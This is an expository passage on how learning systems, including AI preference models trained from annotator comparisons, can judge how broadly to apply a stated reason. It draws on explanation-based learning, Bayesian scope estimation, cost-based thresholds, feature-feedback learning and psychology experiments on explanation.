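Mitchell and colleagues argue that a learner can still learn something from a rule that follows from what it already knew. They point out that the rules of chess imply the best possible strategy, but a person who has just learned the rules is still a long way from knowing it. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, gives the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so a learner benefits from being shown a solution even if it could in principle have worked one out.

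An example also directs the learner towards rules it will need. A theory of cups allows a huge number of designs, most of which nobody will ever make.

Ellman shows how this could work even when nobody states a reason. A student watches a teacher play hearts, a card game in which players try to avoid winning tricks that contain hearts. Someone leads the eight of hearts. The teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two, plays the seven. The student reasons that the teacher wants to lose this trick and to get rid of high cards, which might win later ones. This suggests a rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card certain to lose. In a later trick led with the ten of spades, the student uses the rule to choose the eight of spades over the ace and the four.

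The student has generalized from one card in one suit to a policy for every suit, but only by assuming that the teacher was trying to avoid points. In many versions of hearts, a player who takes every penalty card gets a reward. A teacher trying to take them all might have played the queen, and a student with the wrong theory of the game would have struggled to explain why.

### Proofs that keep too much detail

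DeJong and Mooney (1986) made six objections to this account in *Explanation-Based Learning*, several of them about rules that are too narrow. Suppose the task is to put an ashtray on the end table. The learner has no density for the ashtray, but its theory includes a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, from which it could easily infer that the ashtray is lighter than the table. However, the stacking rule requires a volume and a density, because the original proof used them to establish the box's weight.

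DeJong and Mooney's program GENESIS learned from stories, including one in which John kidnaps Mary, telephones her millionaire father and demands $250,000. The telephone call is part of the explanation, since the father has to know about the demand before he can agree to it. A rule that keeps every detail of the explanation would therefore require kidnappers to use a telephone, even though a ransom note would work as well, and would apply only when the victim is the payer's child.

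DeJong and Mooney proposed organizing the learner's knowledge into *schemas*, general descriptions of familiar activities such as bargaining or capturing someone. When part of a story is an ordinary instance of a schema, the learner keeps the schema and drops the details. When a specific fact matters only because it implies a more general one, the learner keeps only the general fact. Telephoning becomes communicating, and being Mary's father becomes having a close relationship with her. Similarly, in the ashtray problem, a learner that already has several ways to find an object's weight can end the proof at "x weighs less than 5" and leave open how to establish this.

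Schemas can also improve on what the learner observed. In one of DeJong and Mooney's examples, a robot watches an expert assemble a small bench using three straight-line movements and a rotation. Under the original method, the robot would copy all four actions, even if it could infer from its own knowledge that one quicker movement could replace three of them.

These repairs are sensible, but the learner can move to a more general description only if someone has supplied one. Stone's ladder for *Donoghue v Stevenson* had many levels, but a program can use only the levels in its schemas. If the program's only general category above "pharmacist" is "health worker", it may give credit for sending the ibuprofen user to a physiotherapist.

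DeJong and Mooney also object that it matters where an explanation came from. A learner can search for a proof by itself, or someone can give it a hint. They imagine a learner that knows some physics and wants to turn electricity into light. Without help, it might eventually invent the neon lamp. If someone tells it to try tungsten, it is much more likely to invent the ordinary light bulb. A stated reason can work as this kind of hint. "It tells the user to ask a pharmacist" makes the learner look for a proof about referrals and ignore bullet points, but the learner still has to complete the proof.

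### When the person meant something narrower

A proof that a judgment was right may also leave out something the person cared about. Flann and Dietterich (1989), in *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning*, tested what happens when a learner has a theory of a broad concept but the teacher's examples all illustrate a narrower one. The standard method uses the conditions of the proof as the definition of the narrower concept, which is a guess even though the proof is valid.

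Flann and Dietterich used chess, where the rules provide a complete and correct theory. The broad concept, *check with bad exchange*, covers positions in which a player's king is in check and the opponent can win material whatever the player does next. The experiment used this concept and four special cases of it:

- a *knight fork*, in which a knight checks the king and also threatens another piece
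- a *sliding fork*, in which a queen, rook or bishop does the same
- a *general king fork*, in which the piece that gives check can be of any type
- a *skewer*, in which the king has to move out of the way and expose a piece behind it

The standard method received a randomly chosen example in each of 20 trials per concept. An enhanced version, which could ignore how far the pieces had moved, learned "check with bad exchange" every time, so it got one of the five concepts right and over-generalized the other four. A basic version also tied its rules to the particular distances in the example. A third method received 50 examples of each concept and kept only the parts of the proof that the examples shared, but it too found at most one of the five definitions.

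In a fork or a skewer, the piece that gives check also makes the capture. This is essential to the concept, but the rules of chess don't require it, and the proof works just as well with two different pieces. More examples couldn't help a method that looked only at the proofs. Flann and Dietterich could have rewritten the theory to include the missing condition, but they would have had to know what the learner was supposed to discover.

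Their own method, *induction over explanations*, compares the proofs from several examples and checks what fills each position in the part the proofs share. If a position has the same value in every example, the learner makes that value a condition. If two positions have the same value as each other in every example, the learner requires them to match.

They illustrate this with cups. The first is all plastic, the second has plastic sides and a metal bottom, and the third is all china. The theory requires only that the materials be light and non-porous. The learner concludes from the first two cups that the sides must be plastic, and from the first and third that the sides and bottom must be the same material. The standard method can express only two definitions of a cup with this theory, while induction over explanations can express 58.

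In the chess experiment, induction over explanations found all five definitions, both with a theory Flann had written and with one Stuart Russell had written independently, so the result didn't depend on one convenient way of describing chess. To have a 99% chance of reaching exactly the right definition, it needed 8 random examples of a knight fork, 9 of a skewer, 14 of a sliding fork, 35 of the general king fork and 38 of check with bad exchange.

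The broader concepts take longer because the learner begins with every coincidence in its first example and drops each one only when a later example breaks it. Flann and Dietterich give a simplified model. Suppose k features are irrelevant, each takes one of d equally likely values, and the features are independent. A given feature has the same value in all of m examples with probability (1/d)^(m−1). The chance that the learner has eliminated every coincidence is therefore

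(1 − (1/d)^(m−1))^k

With 10 irrelevant features that each have 8 possible values, 5 examples are enough to raise this chance above 99%. If the features have only 2 values each, the learner needs 11 examples. Uneven distributions make the problem worse. A knight was the checking piece in only about one in ten general king forks, so the learner often received a long run of examples with only queens, rooks and bishops, and its rule excluded knights.

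The same would happen with comparisons about medical advice. If every example of a good referral sends the user to a pharmacist, the learner will make "pharmacist" a condition, and one example with a warfarin clinic would remove it. If every preferred answer also uses bullet points, the learner may wrongly make those a condition too, but only if its theory makes formatting part of the explanation. Otherwise the method ignores formatting, which is an advantage over a preference model that treats every difference between the answers as a possible cause.

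The chess results come from unusually favourable conditions, with a perfect theory and every example correctly labelled. With induction over explanations, one mislabelled example is enough to remove a condition permanently, and people who compare AI answers make many mistakes.

### When the domain theory is wrong

Danyluk (1989) describes the basic problem with explanation-based learning in *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods*. The method requires a theory that is complete, correct and tractable, and we have no such theory for most complicated subjects. Incompleteness, incorrectness and intractability each affect the scope of the learned rule differently.

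An *incomplete* theory lacks relevant knowledge. If the theory omits the fact that warfarin hinders clotting, the learner may be unable to prove that a referral helps someone who takes warfarin and wants ibuprofen, and it will then under-generalize. If the theory omits the fact that vomiting blood is an emergency, the learner may "prove" that the user can wait for the pharmacy to open, and so over-generalize. Missing knowledge can therefore make a rule too narrow if it would have supported the conclusion, or too broad if it would have defeated it.

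An *incorrect* theory contains something false. The stacking learner's belief that every end table weighs 5 makes its rule too permissive for light tables and too strict for heavy ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this theory can also contradict itself, because the weight the learner calculates from a table's volume and density may differ from the default of 5.

A theory is *intractable* if it contains the answer but the learner can't work it out in a reasonable time. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move is good, but proving it from the rules alone would take too long. People instead use approximations, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe. The approximation limits how far the learner can trust the resulting rule, since a king's own pieces sometimes block its escape and allow a knight to give checkmate.

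Rajamoney and DeJong (1987), in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, list signs that a learner's theory is imperfect. The proof may have a gap, or the learner may reach contradictory conclusions, find several explanations where only one can be right, or run out of time or memory. A gap is easy to detect, and a learner that finds one usually won't generalize. A false premise is harder to detect because it can produce a complete proof with no contradiction. A learner that checks only for these signs will therefore miss many cases where it extends a reason too far, even though it detects many where its theory is too incomplete to extend one.

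In one of Rajamoney and DeJong's examples, a learner sees someone heat a mixture of alcohol and water, and a liquid collects in a second container. The learner doesn't know which component boils first, so it can construct three explanations, in which the new liquid is alcohol, water or a mixture. Only the first describes a way to purify alcohol. They propose designing an experiment to identify the liquid before generalizing.

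The ibuprofen comparison also has more than one possible explanation. The referral may be valuable because the pharmacist can find out which tablets the user takes or recommend a different painkiller. If the user has already listed every medicine they take, only the second explanation still applies. The learner can run a simple experiment by asking the person whether they would still want the referral in that case.

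### Using further examples to correct the theory

Other repairs use more examples. Michael Lebowitz's UNIMEM, which Mitchell and colleagues describe, first looks for patterns in data and then tries to explain them. It might find that members of Congress from the Midwest vote for farm subsidies, and use its knowledge of politics to check whether this makes sense. This helps to remove accidental patterns, but it can also remove a real one that the theory can't explain.

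The program can also explain the examples first and then combine the explanations. Smadar Kedar-Cabelli suggested explaining a second example by analogy with the first and merging the two explanations. If a ceramic mug is graspable because it has a handle, and a polystyrene cup because it is conical, the merged rule can require "a handle or a conical shape". Or it can require only that the cup be graspable, which is more general but harder to check. In the pharmacist example, the rule could likewise list approved people to refer users to, or require only that the person can find out the missing fact.

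Raymond Mooney developed two systems that allow for a faulty theory, both summarized on the UT Austin Machine Learning Research Group's *Publications* page. IOU starts with an overly general theory, uses it to explain what it can, and then looks for patterns in the features left unexplained. It learned more accurate concepts from fewer examples than a method that used data alone. EITHER revises the theory itself when examples conflict with it.

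IOU suggests a practical way to treat a stated reason. The learner can accept that referrals matter, use its medical knowledge to explain most of the person's choices, and search the choices it can't explain for conditions it has missed. If the person keeps rejecting referrals when the user has severe symptoms, the learner can infer that urgency matters without being told. But this takes several comparisons, including some about urgent questions, so it doesn't achieve the original goal of learning the rule from one example.

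### A stated reason is only part of a proof

When people explain a judgment, they rarely give anything like the proof in the stacking example. The person who preferred the longer ibuprofen answer said only that it contains a referral. A proof would also need the unspoken conditions discussed earlier, such as that the user can safely wait. The rule becomes broader with each condition the learner fails to supply.

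The proof would also need the premise that nothing else about the two answers matters more than the referral. Omitting this premise causes a different kind of error, about how much weight the reason should have. In explanation-based generalization, a conclusion follows whenever the conditions of the proof hold, and no further fact can outweigh them. This suits definitions better than preferences. A learner that ignored opposing reasons would prefer any answer with a referral, including the one that wrongly allows ten ibuprofen tablets a day.

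Patrick Winston's 1983 program ANALOGY relied on short reasons. Its domain knowledge consisted of descriptions of familiar objects with notes about causes, such as that a suitcase is graspable because it has a handle. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the program had no general laws behind these notes and treated each one as if it held for every object.

DeJong and Mooney illustrate how this goes wrong with a cup that has a suitcase handle over the top, something like a small pail. The handle makes the cup easy to lift, but the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. The reason was good for suitcases but failed for the cup because the cup has another purpose that the handle interferes with. They suggest that a learner should tolerate some errors like this, since checking every possible interaction beforehand would take far too long. When a rule fails, the learner can go back through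 its proof, find the step responsible and add a condition there.

ANALOGY allowed for some exceptions. According to Ellman, its rule for cups classified an object with a handle and the other required features as a cup unless there was some reason to think it wasn't stable, liftable, graspable or an open vessel. This makes the rule defeasible, like Horty's defaults, but the program still has to detect the exceptions. None of these conditions concerns drinking, so the pail would still count as a cup.

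A developer could ask a language model to fill in the missing premises, or to propose the dimensions on which two answers differ. The model would then serve as the domain theory, and its errors about the domain would become errors in the rule's scope. It might also produce several plausible arguments for the same choice, each with a different scope. But if the premises are written down, the person who made the judgment can check them. Someone who never thought to mention waiting could still correct a premise such as "users with side effects can wait until the pharmacy opens" before the learner applied it to an emergency.

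## Estimating scope from probabilities and costs

A learner can rarely prove how far a reason extends, but it can estimate how probable each possible scope is. It must also consider the harm each kind of error would do, because applying a reason too broadly may do more or less harm than applying it too narrowly.

### Why an example can favour a narrow scope

The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set out a general account of this kind in 2001. They imagine a doctor who examines one healthy patient, measures a hormone level of 60, and wonders which other levels are healthy. The healthy range could be 55 to 65, 20 to 90, or any other interval that contains 60. The doctor gives each interval a probability, and the probability that 70 is healthy is the sum of the probabilities of the intervals that include 70.

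The doctor updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of the evidence depends on how the example arose. Suppose someone chose the patient at random from healthy people, and all healthy levels are equally common. The chance of seeing exactly 60 is 1/10 if the healthy range contains 10 levels, but only 1/70 if it contains 70. The example therefore favours the narrower range, an effect called the *size principle*.

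The preference for small hypotheses grows quickly with more examples. Suppose a computer randomly picks four numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a secret rule: 60, 80, 10 and 30. There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers in that range, so these examples favour "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by a factor of (50/10)⁴ = 625. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for all four to end in zero.

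The size principle does not apply when examples are chosen without regard to the scope. If the doctor tested whoever came in and this person happened to be healthy, the result rules out ranges that exclude 60, but gives no reason to prefer a narrow range to a wide one. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this *weak sampling*, as opposed to *strong sampling*, where examples are drawn from inside the true scope. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, but not consistently.

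### The pharmacist example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reason "it tells the user to ask a pharmacist" has three possible scopes, each contained in the next, and the learner initially gives them equal probability. The ibuprofen comparison falls within the smallest scope.

| Scope | Cases | Probability after the example | Chance that a speaker would cite this reason | Probability after the example and the reason |
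|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets | 4 | 81% | 0.1 | 54% |
| Drug interactions | 20 | 16% | 0.3 | 33% |
| All medical questions | 100 | 3% | 0.6 | 13% |

The third column applies the size principle. The chances of drawing this case are 1/4, 1/20 and 1/100. Dividing each by their sum, 0.31, gives 81%, 16% and 3%.

The learner can also use the person's wording as evidence. Someone who cared only about blood pressure tablets would probably have mentioned them, while someone thinking of medical questions in general would have had less to add. The fourth column represents this difference. Multiplying 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01 by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.025, 0.015 and 0.006, and dividing each product by their sum gives the last column. The narrow scope is still the most probable, but by a much smaller margin.

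The warfarin question is in the middle and largest scopes but not the smallest, so the probability that the reason covers it is 33% + 13% = 46%. The case of the user who is vomiting blood is only in the largest scope, so the probability that the reason covers it is 13%.

These estimates assume strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the sizes of the scopes don't matter, and their probabilities depend only on the speaker's habits. They become 10%, 30% and 60%, which raises the probability for warfarin to 90% and for vomiting blood to 60%. A developer therefore needs to know how the comparison was chosen. Questions taken from ordinary users arise independently of any annotator's reason, so weak sampling is the natural assumption. If the annotator made up the ibuprofen question to illustrate a principle, strong sampling would be more plausible.

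### How probable is probable enough?

Let p be the probability that the reason covers a new case. If the learner applies the reason, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost we can call W, for wrongful application. If it doesn't apply the reason, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost O, for wrongful omission. Applying the reason has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)W < pO

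which rearranges to

p > W / (W + O)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If omission is twice as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to 1/3. At that threshold, using the probabilities in the last column of the table, the learner extends the reason to the warfarin case (46%) but not to the user vomiting blood (13%). It gives credit for the referral in the warfarin case even though it assigns a probability below 50% to the reason applying there.

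This is standard in decision theory. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In his example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 payment only if it is above about 23%.

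The harm from wrongly extending a reason also varies from case to case. Wrongly rewarding a referral may waste someone's trip to the pharmacy if the question is about warfarin, but may delay urgent treatment if the user is vomiting blood. If the mistake in the emergency is ten times as bad as failing to extend the reason when it applies, the threshold for extending it rises to 10/11, or 91%. Even a learner that put the probability at 60% because it assumed weak sampling would not extend the reason to the emergency. A good estimate of the harm can therefore protect against a poor estimate of the scope, but only if the learner recognizes the emergency.

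Elkan recommends estimating probabilities from the original training data and then applying the costs, rather than rebalancing the examples to make a classifier more cautious. This suits stated reasons because the same estimate of what a person meant can be used in both a chatbot for patients and a tool for pharmacists, where mistakes have different costs. The threshold only determines whether the reason counts, so an answer with a referral can still be judged worse than one with the correct dose.

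### When to ask

The learner may also be able to ask the person, which takes up their time. Suppose wrongful application costs 1 and wrongful omission costs 2. For the warfarin question, applying the reason has an expected cost of 0.54 and omitting it has an expected cost of 0.91, so without asking, the learner should apply it. If a reliable answer would remove all risk of a mistake, the learner should ask whenever the question costs less than 0.54. For the user vomiting blood, omitting the reason has an expected cost of only 0.26, so asking is worth less. This is true even if wrongful application would be disastrous, because the learner would already avoid that mistake by omitting the reason.

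*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that can ask several questions. For each question, the agent calculates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question is worth its cost. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people similarly ask for clarification when even their best available action risks being much worse than what they could achieve with all the relevant information.

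An informative question doesn't help with a decision if every answer leads to the same choice. Suppose the learner must decide about warfarin, but asks whether the reason covers the user vomiting blood. If the person says yes, the reason must have the largest scope, which includes warfarin. If the person says no, the probability for warfarin falls to 37.5%, which is still above the threshold of 1/3, so the learner applies the reason to warfarin in either case. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests an assistant that asks only when the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking against a variant that looks for the most informative question.

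Asking about scope is more useful when the learner will face many similar cases. If fifty users will ask about warfarin, one reliable answer prevents an expected cost of about 27, instead of 0.54 for one user. This is a good reason to ask annotators while collecting the data, even if they find the question tedious.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method in which the annotator, after each choice, sees plain-language statements of what the preference model would infer from it, and can affirm, remove or change them. The corrections influence the model's later estimates. Because the statements describe the direction and strength of a preference, editing them mainly corrects its weight. For annotators to correct its scope, the statements would need to include conditions, such as "you prefer a referral when the question is about drug interactions".

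### Corrections that name a difference

It can be easier to say why two cases differ than to state a rule for both. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, designed a method for learning from such differences. The learner predicts a label for a new case and justifies it by citing an earlier case with that label. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher gives the right label and names a feature that separates the two cases. In their example, the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water.

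This is close to what judges do when they distinguish a precedent. "Lives in water" only has to separate the group of fish that includes seahorses from the group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't define fish, since whales live in water too.

The method relies on these assumptions:

- The cases fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know, and all the cases in a group have the same label.
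- For any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of every case in one and false of every case in the other.
- The teacher always gives the right label and a feature that separates the whole groups, not just the two cases.

The learner remembers its first case as a default and builds a list of rules, each with a label, an example and some conditions. When a new case arrives, it proceeds like this:

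1. If the case satisfies a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label and cites its example. If this is wrong, it adds a condition to the rule that excludes cases with the feature the teacher named.
2. If the case satisfies no rule, the learner predicts the label of its first case and cites that case. If this is wrong, it creates a rule with the new case as the example and the teacher's feature as the first condition.

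Suppose the labels are "credit the referral" and "don't credit it", and the first case is the original ibuprofen question, where the referral gets credit. The learner correctly extends the credit to the warfarin case, but also wrongly extends it to the user vomiting blood. The teacher says that this case is urgent, so the learner adds a rule that urgent questions get no credit. Next, a traveller about to board a flight asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets. The learner withholds credit, citing the user vomiting blood. The teacher replies that the traveller has no dangerous symptoms, so the learner narrows its rule to urgent questions from people with dangerous symptoms. The two corrections specify a limit on credit that the original reason left open.

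Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the learner makes at most m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups. A rule applies to every case in the group its example came from, so each group produces at most one rule, and there are at most m rules. A rule starts with one condition, and each condition added later excludes all of at least one other group, so a rule has at most m conditions. Every mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, so the learner makes at most m × m mistakes, or 16 with four groups.

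This limit holds however many possible features there are, even infinitely many. This is a large advantage over learning from labels alone. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, give an example in which one feature out of infinitely many determines the label. A learner that sees only labels can be wrong every time if the cases are chosen to defeat it, but one that receives explanations makes at most one mistake, because the teacher's first correction names the feature.

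Dasgupta and colleagues also tried their method on a dataset of 101 animals described by 21 features. In one run it made 14 mistakes before learning all the labels. A program chose the separating features at random, so the result shows that the method can work with fairly careless explanations, but not that people would give suitable ones. The limit of m² also counts all mistakes equally, so an error about a user vomiting blood counts as only one of the 16. Developers should therefore make these corrections on hypothetical cases before anyone relies on the system.

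### When some cases are exceptions

The proof requires a perfect teacher and cases that fit the groups. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow up to k exceptions, which may be mistakes by the teacher or awkward cases such as the platypus. They prove that giving each exception its own group can fail badly. A single feature must still separate each of the other groups from the exception, which may require splitting them into many small groups. With d features, one exception can turn a single group into at least d + 1. The number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of groups, so the guarantee sets no limit on mistakes if the number of features is unlimited.

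Their learner is slower to change its mind. It adds a condition to a rule only when the teacher has named the same feature more than s times for that rule, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could all point to that feature. It also deletes a rule that has attracted too many conditions or too many scattered objections, because only a rule created from an exception can do so. The number of mistakes is then at most

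(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

With four groups, two exceptions and s = 1, this comes to 60. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) later gave a simpler method with a limit of m(m − 1) + mk, or 20 in the same example. The method accepts every correction immediately, but deletes a rule once that rule has m conditions.

For teachers in general, exceptions can be much more damaging. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher (d now stands for mistakes, not features), k exceptions can raise that limit to (k + 1)d + k, and no method can do much better in every such problem. With five exceptions, a limit of 10 mistakes can rise to 65. An explanation that prevents many mistakes when it is right can therefore cause many when it is wrong. This matters for stated reasons because people can sincerely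 explain choices they never made.

### The two numbers that are hardest to get

Learning from corrections avoids estimating how probable each scope is, but it needs a teacher who is available whenever the learner errs. A learner with only one comparison and one reason has to start from a prior, its probabilities before seeing the evidence. In the pharmacist example, the prior was equal for all three scopes. If the learner had started with 60% for the narrowest scope and 20% for each of the others, the final probability for warfarin would have been 22% instead of 46%, and the learner would not have extended the reason.

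Equal probabilities aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the list divides up the possible scopes. Splitting "drug interactions" into two slightly different scopes would raise its share from a third to a half, and the ladder of rules for *Donoghue v Stevenson* showed that there are many levels of generality to choose from. The size principle doesn't remove the need for a prior. "Multiples of ten, except 20 and 70" has only eight members, so the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 are about 2.4 times as likely under it as under "multiples of ten". People still reject it because it seemed so improbable beforehand. A learner needs a similar prior to reject "medical questions, except on Sundays".

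The speaker's habits of explanation matter just as much. If people would give the same short reason whatever scope they had in mind, perhaps because they were typing quickly, the reason would no longer favour the wider scopes, and the probability for warfarin would drop back to 19%, below the threshold. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely a speaker is to give a piece of advice under each possible theory of a game. The paper acknowledges that this is not an accurate model of human speakers, but notes that only the relative probabilities matter. That helps with errors that affect every scope equally, but not with overestimates of how often people state their conditions.

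The form of a piece of advice is a clue to how broadly the speaker means it to apply. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to advise mushroom-picking tourists. Some tourists would visit only the patch on the screen, while others would go on to unseen patches. Participants mostly told the first group which mushroom to take and told the second what a feature was worth, for example that spotted mushrooms were good. A simulated listener that inferred from the form of the advice how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned an average reward of 0.94 in later patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the words literally. Participants chose their advice from menus with fixed meanings, and free-text reasons would be harder to interpret.

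Making a wrong assumption about the speaker can be worse than making none. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that assumed speakers were looking further ahead than they were over-generalized and did worse than a literal listener. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a related danger for a robot watching someone stay on the pavement. If the robot thinks the person is teaching it, it will infer that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher could have crossed the grass to show that this was allowed. But someone just walking home might stay on the pavement for no particular reason.

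Milli and Dragan prove that, under mild assumptions, a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person. In data from 60 people, the robot that assumed no teaching did at least as well as the one that assumed teaching, even when people were trying to teach. This held even when the second robot estimated how much each person was teaching. These results are a reason not to infer too much from what an annotator leaves out, such as any mention of blood pressure tablets.

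A developer could estimate both the prior and the habits of explanation from a pilot study. Participants would give their reasons and then judge a few contrasting questions, such as the ones about warfarin, vomiting blood and the tenancy agreement. Their answers would show how often people intend each scope, and comparing the answers with the reasons would show how people tend to word their reasons when they intend a given scope.

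## Experiments on how people give reasons and generalize from them

The calculations in the previous section depend on how often people intend each scope and how they word a reason when they intend it. Psychologists haven't measured either directly, but they have tested how far people generalize from an explained case and what they infer from other people's explanations. They have also tested whether the reason someone gives for a choice influenced that choice.

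### Learning a plan from one story

After the program GENESIS learned a general kidnapping scheme from one story, Ahn, Mooney and colleagues (1987), in *Schema Acquisition from One Example*, tested whether students at the University of Illinois could also learn a general scheme from one story. In one of their three stories, four friends each want to buy something expensive, but each has only $60 to spare every third month. They pool their money, draw lots, and take turns spending the $240. Such schemes exist in Korea and India, so the researchers discarded data from any student who already knew of them.

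Some features of this plan are essential, such as that everyone must contribute the same amount and each friend must get a turn. Others, such as the number of friends and what they buy, could change. When 11 students described the general method behind each story, they mentioned 84% of the essential features and generalized or left out 88% of the incidental ones. In a second experiment, eight students wrote new stories that used the same methods, and kept to 90% of the requirements. Seven others, who had read an abstract description instead of a story, kept to 87%.

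In a third experiment, students answered yes/no questions about what each plan required. Those who had read the stories got 83% right, and those who had read the abstract descriptions got 81%. Many of the answers marked wrong were reasonable. One student, asked whether there must be as many meetings as members, said no, because the group could collect money every week and pay it out once a month. That arrangement would work, and the student had found a broader rule than the researchers had in mind.

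Groups of seven to ten are too small to show that a story teaches as well as an abstract description, but the scores suggest that people can often separate what matters in one example from what doesn't if they understand why the plan works. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't help someone learn what happens at a wedding, where much of the ceremony is convention.

People also have to use their background knowledge. In a later study by Ahn, Brewer and Mooney, *Schema acquisition from a single example* (1992), participants learned the relevant background during the experiment, and they generalized successfully from one example only if they had actively used it.

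### Explanations and contrasting examples teach different things

*Similarity-Based and Explanation-Based Learning of Explanatory and Nonexplanatory Information* (Ahn and Brewer, 1988) compared the effects of background knowledge and a second example. Fifty-two students read a passage that described one potlatch without explaining it. In a potlatch, a chief in northwestern North America gave away valuables to raise his status. The students answered 16 yes/no questions about what such ceremonies require, read one of four second passages (13 students per passage), and answered the questions again.

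The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the second passage. Guessing would score 50%.

| What students had to recognize | Similar ceremony | Contrasting ceremony | Contrasting ceremony with background | General account with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with an explanation (the host gains status) | 54 → 54 | 44 → 54 | 54 → 77 | 52 → 87 |
| Variable details with an explanation (which valuables he gives) | 44 → 46 | 48 → 48 | 54 → 81 | 50 → 77 |
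| Requirements without an explanation (he looks at the guests before the dancing) | 77 → 81 | 75 → 69 | 73 → 65 | 88 → 65 |
| Variable details without an explanation (which gate the guests use) | 29 → 27 | 29 → 81 | 33 → 58 | 13 → 39 |

Background knowledge helped students understand the parts of the ceremony that had a purpose, while a contrasting ceremony alone barely helped with this. The contrasting ceremony was better than background knowledge for learning that the gate didn't matter. Students learned almost nothing from a second ceremony with the same details, just as more data of the same kind doesn't show that a feature is spurious.

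After the first passage, students did much worse than chance on the last row because they assumed that incidental details were required. Ahn and Brewer suggest that readers may expect anything an author mentions to be important. Someone who hears "because it tells the user to ask a pharmacist" could make the same mistake and conclude that only a pharmacist will do. A second comparison, in which the person who gave the reason also prefers a referral to a warfarin clinic, would correct this. Explaining what the pharmacist is for would help with cases that neither comparison covers.

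### Explaining makes people look for broader patterns

People in those studies generalized from material that others had written, but giving an explanation oneself also affects how one generalizes. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people drawings of eight robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three glorps had square bodies and three drents had round ones, so body shape classified 75% of the robots correctly. Every robot had differently shaped feet, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' were flat, a pattern that was harder to spot.

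Half the participants explained why each robot might belong to its type, and the other half described it. Both groups had 50 seconds per robot. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. More describers than explainers reported a rule based on body shape (40 against 14). Explaining therefore made people more likely to find the foot rule, which covered every case, but not more likely to find a rule at all.

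The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but in concrete terms, such as "triangle". The explainers used more words that could apply to several robots, such as "pointy". The describers also remembered most of the robots better.

Williams and Lombrozo ran a second experiment in which the comparison group thought aloud instead of describing, because describing might have hindered people. They told all 240 participants that they would later have to classify robots, which made the request to explain less likely to serve as a hint to look for a rule. Of the 120 explainers, 48 found the foot rule, compared with 16 of the 120 who thought aloud. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* (2020) separated coming up with a possible rule from judging it against the evidence, and found that explaining helps people come up with one.

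Most explainers still missed the foot rule, so asking people for reasons doesn't guarantee that they will find the best generalization. Asking may also change the judgments they report. An annotator who has to explain a preference may start to think in broader terms, such as "someone qualified" instead of "a pharmacist", and then judge later answers by a standard they didn't have at the start.

### When the pattern has exceptions

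A preference for broad patterns is harmful when the patterns are unreliable. In Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), 240 people learned to classify ten vehicles as "Dax" or "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could succeed by memorizing the colours. The two types also followed a pattern, with one having features suited to cold climates and the other to warm ones. This pattern always held for half the participants, but for the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke it in every round, and the exceptions changed from round to round.

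Participants saw the correct answer after each guess, then either explained it or thought aloud. They continued until they classified all ten vehicles correctly or had completed 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never reached a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In both versions, explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse.

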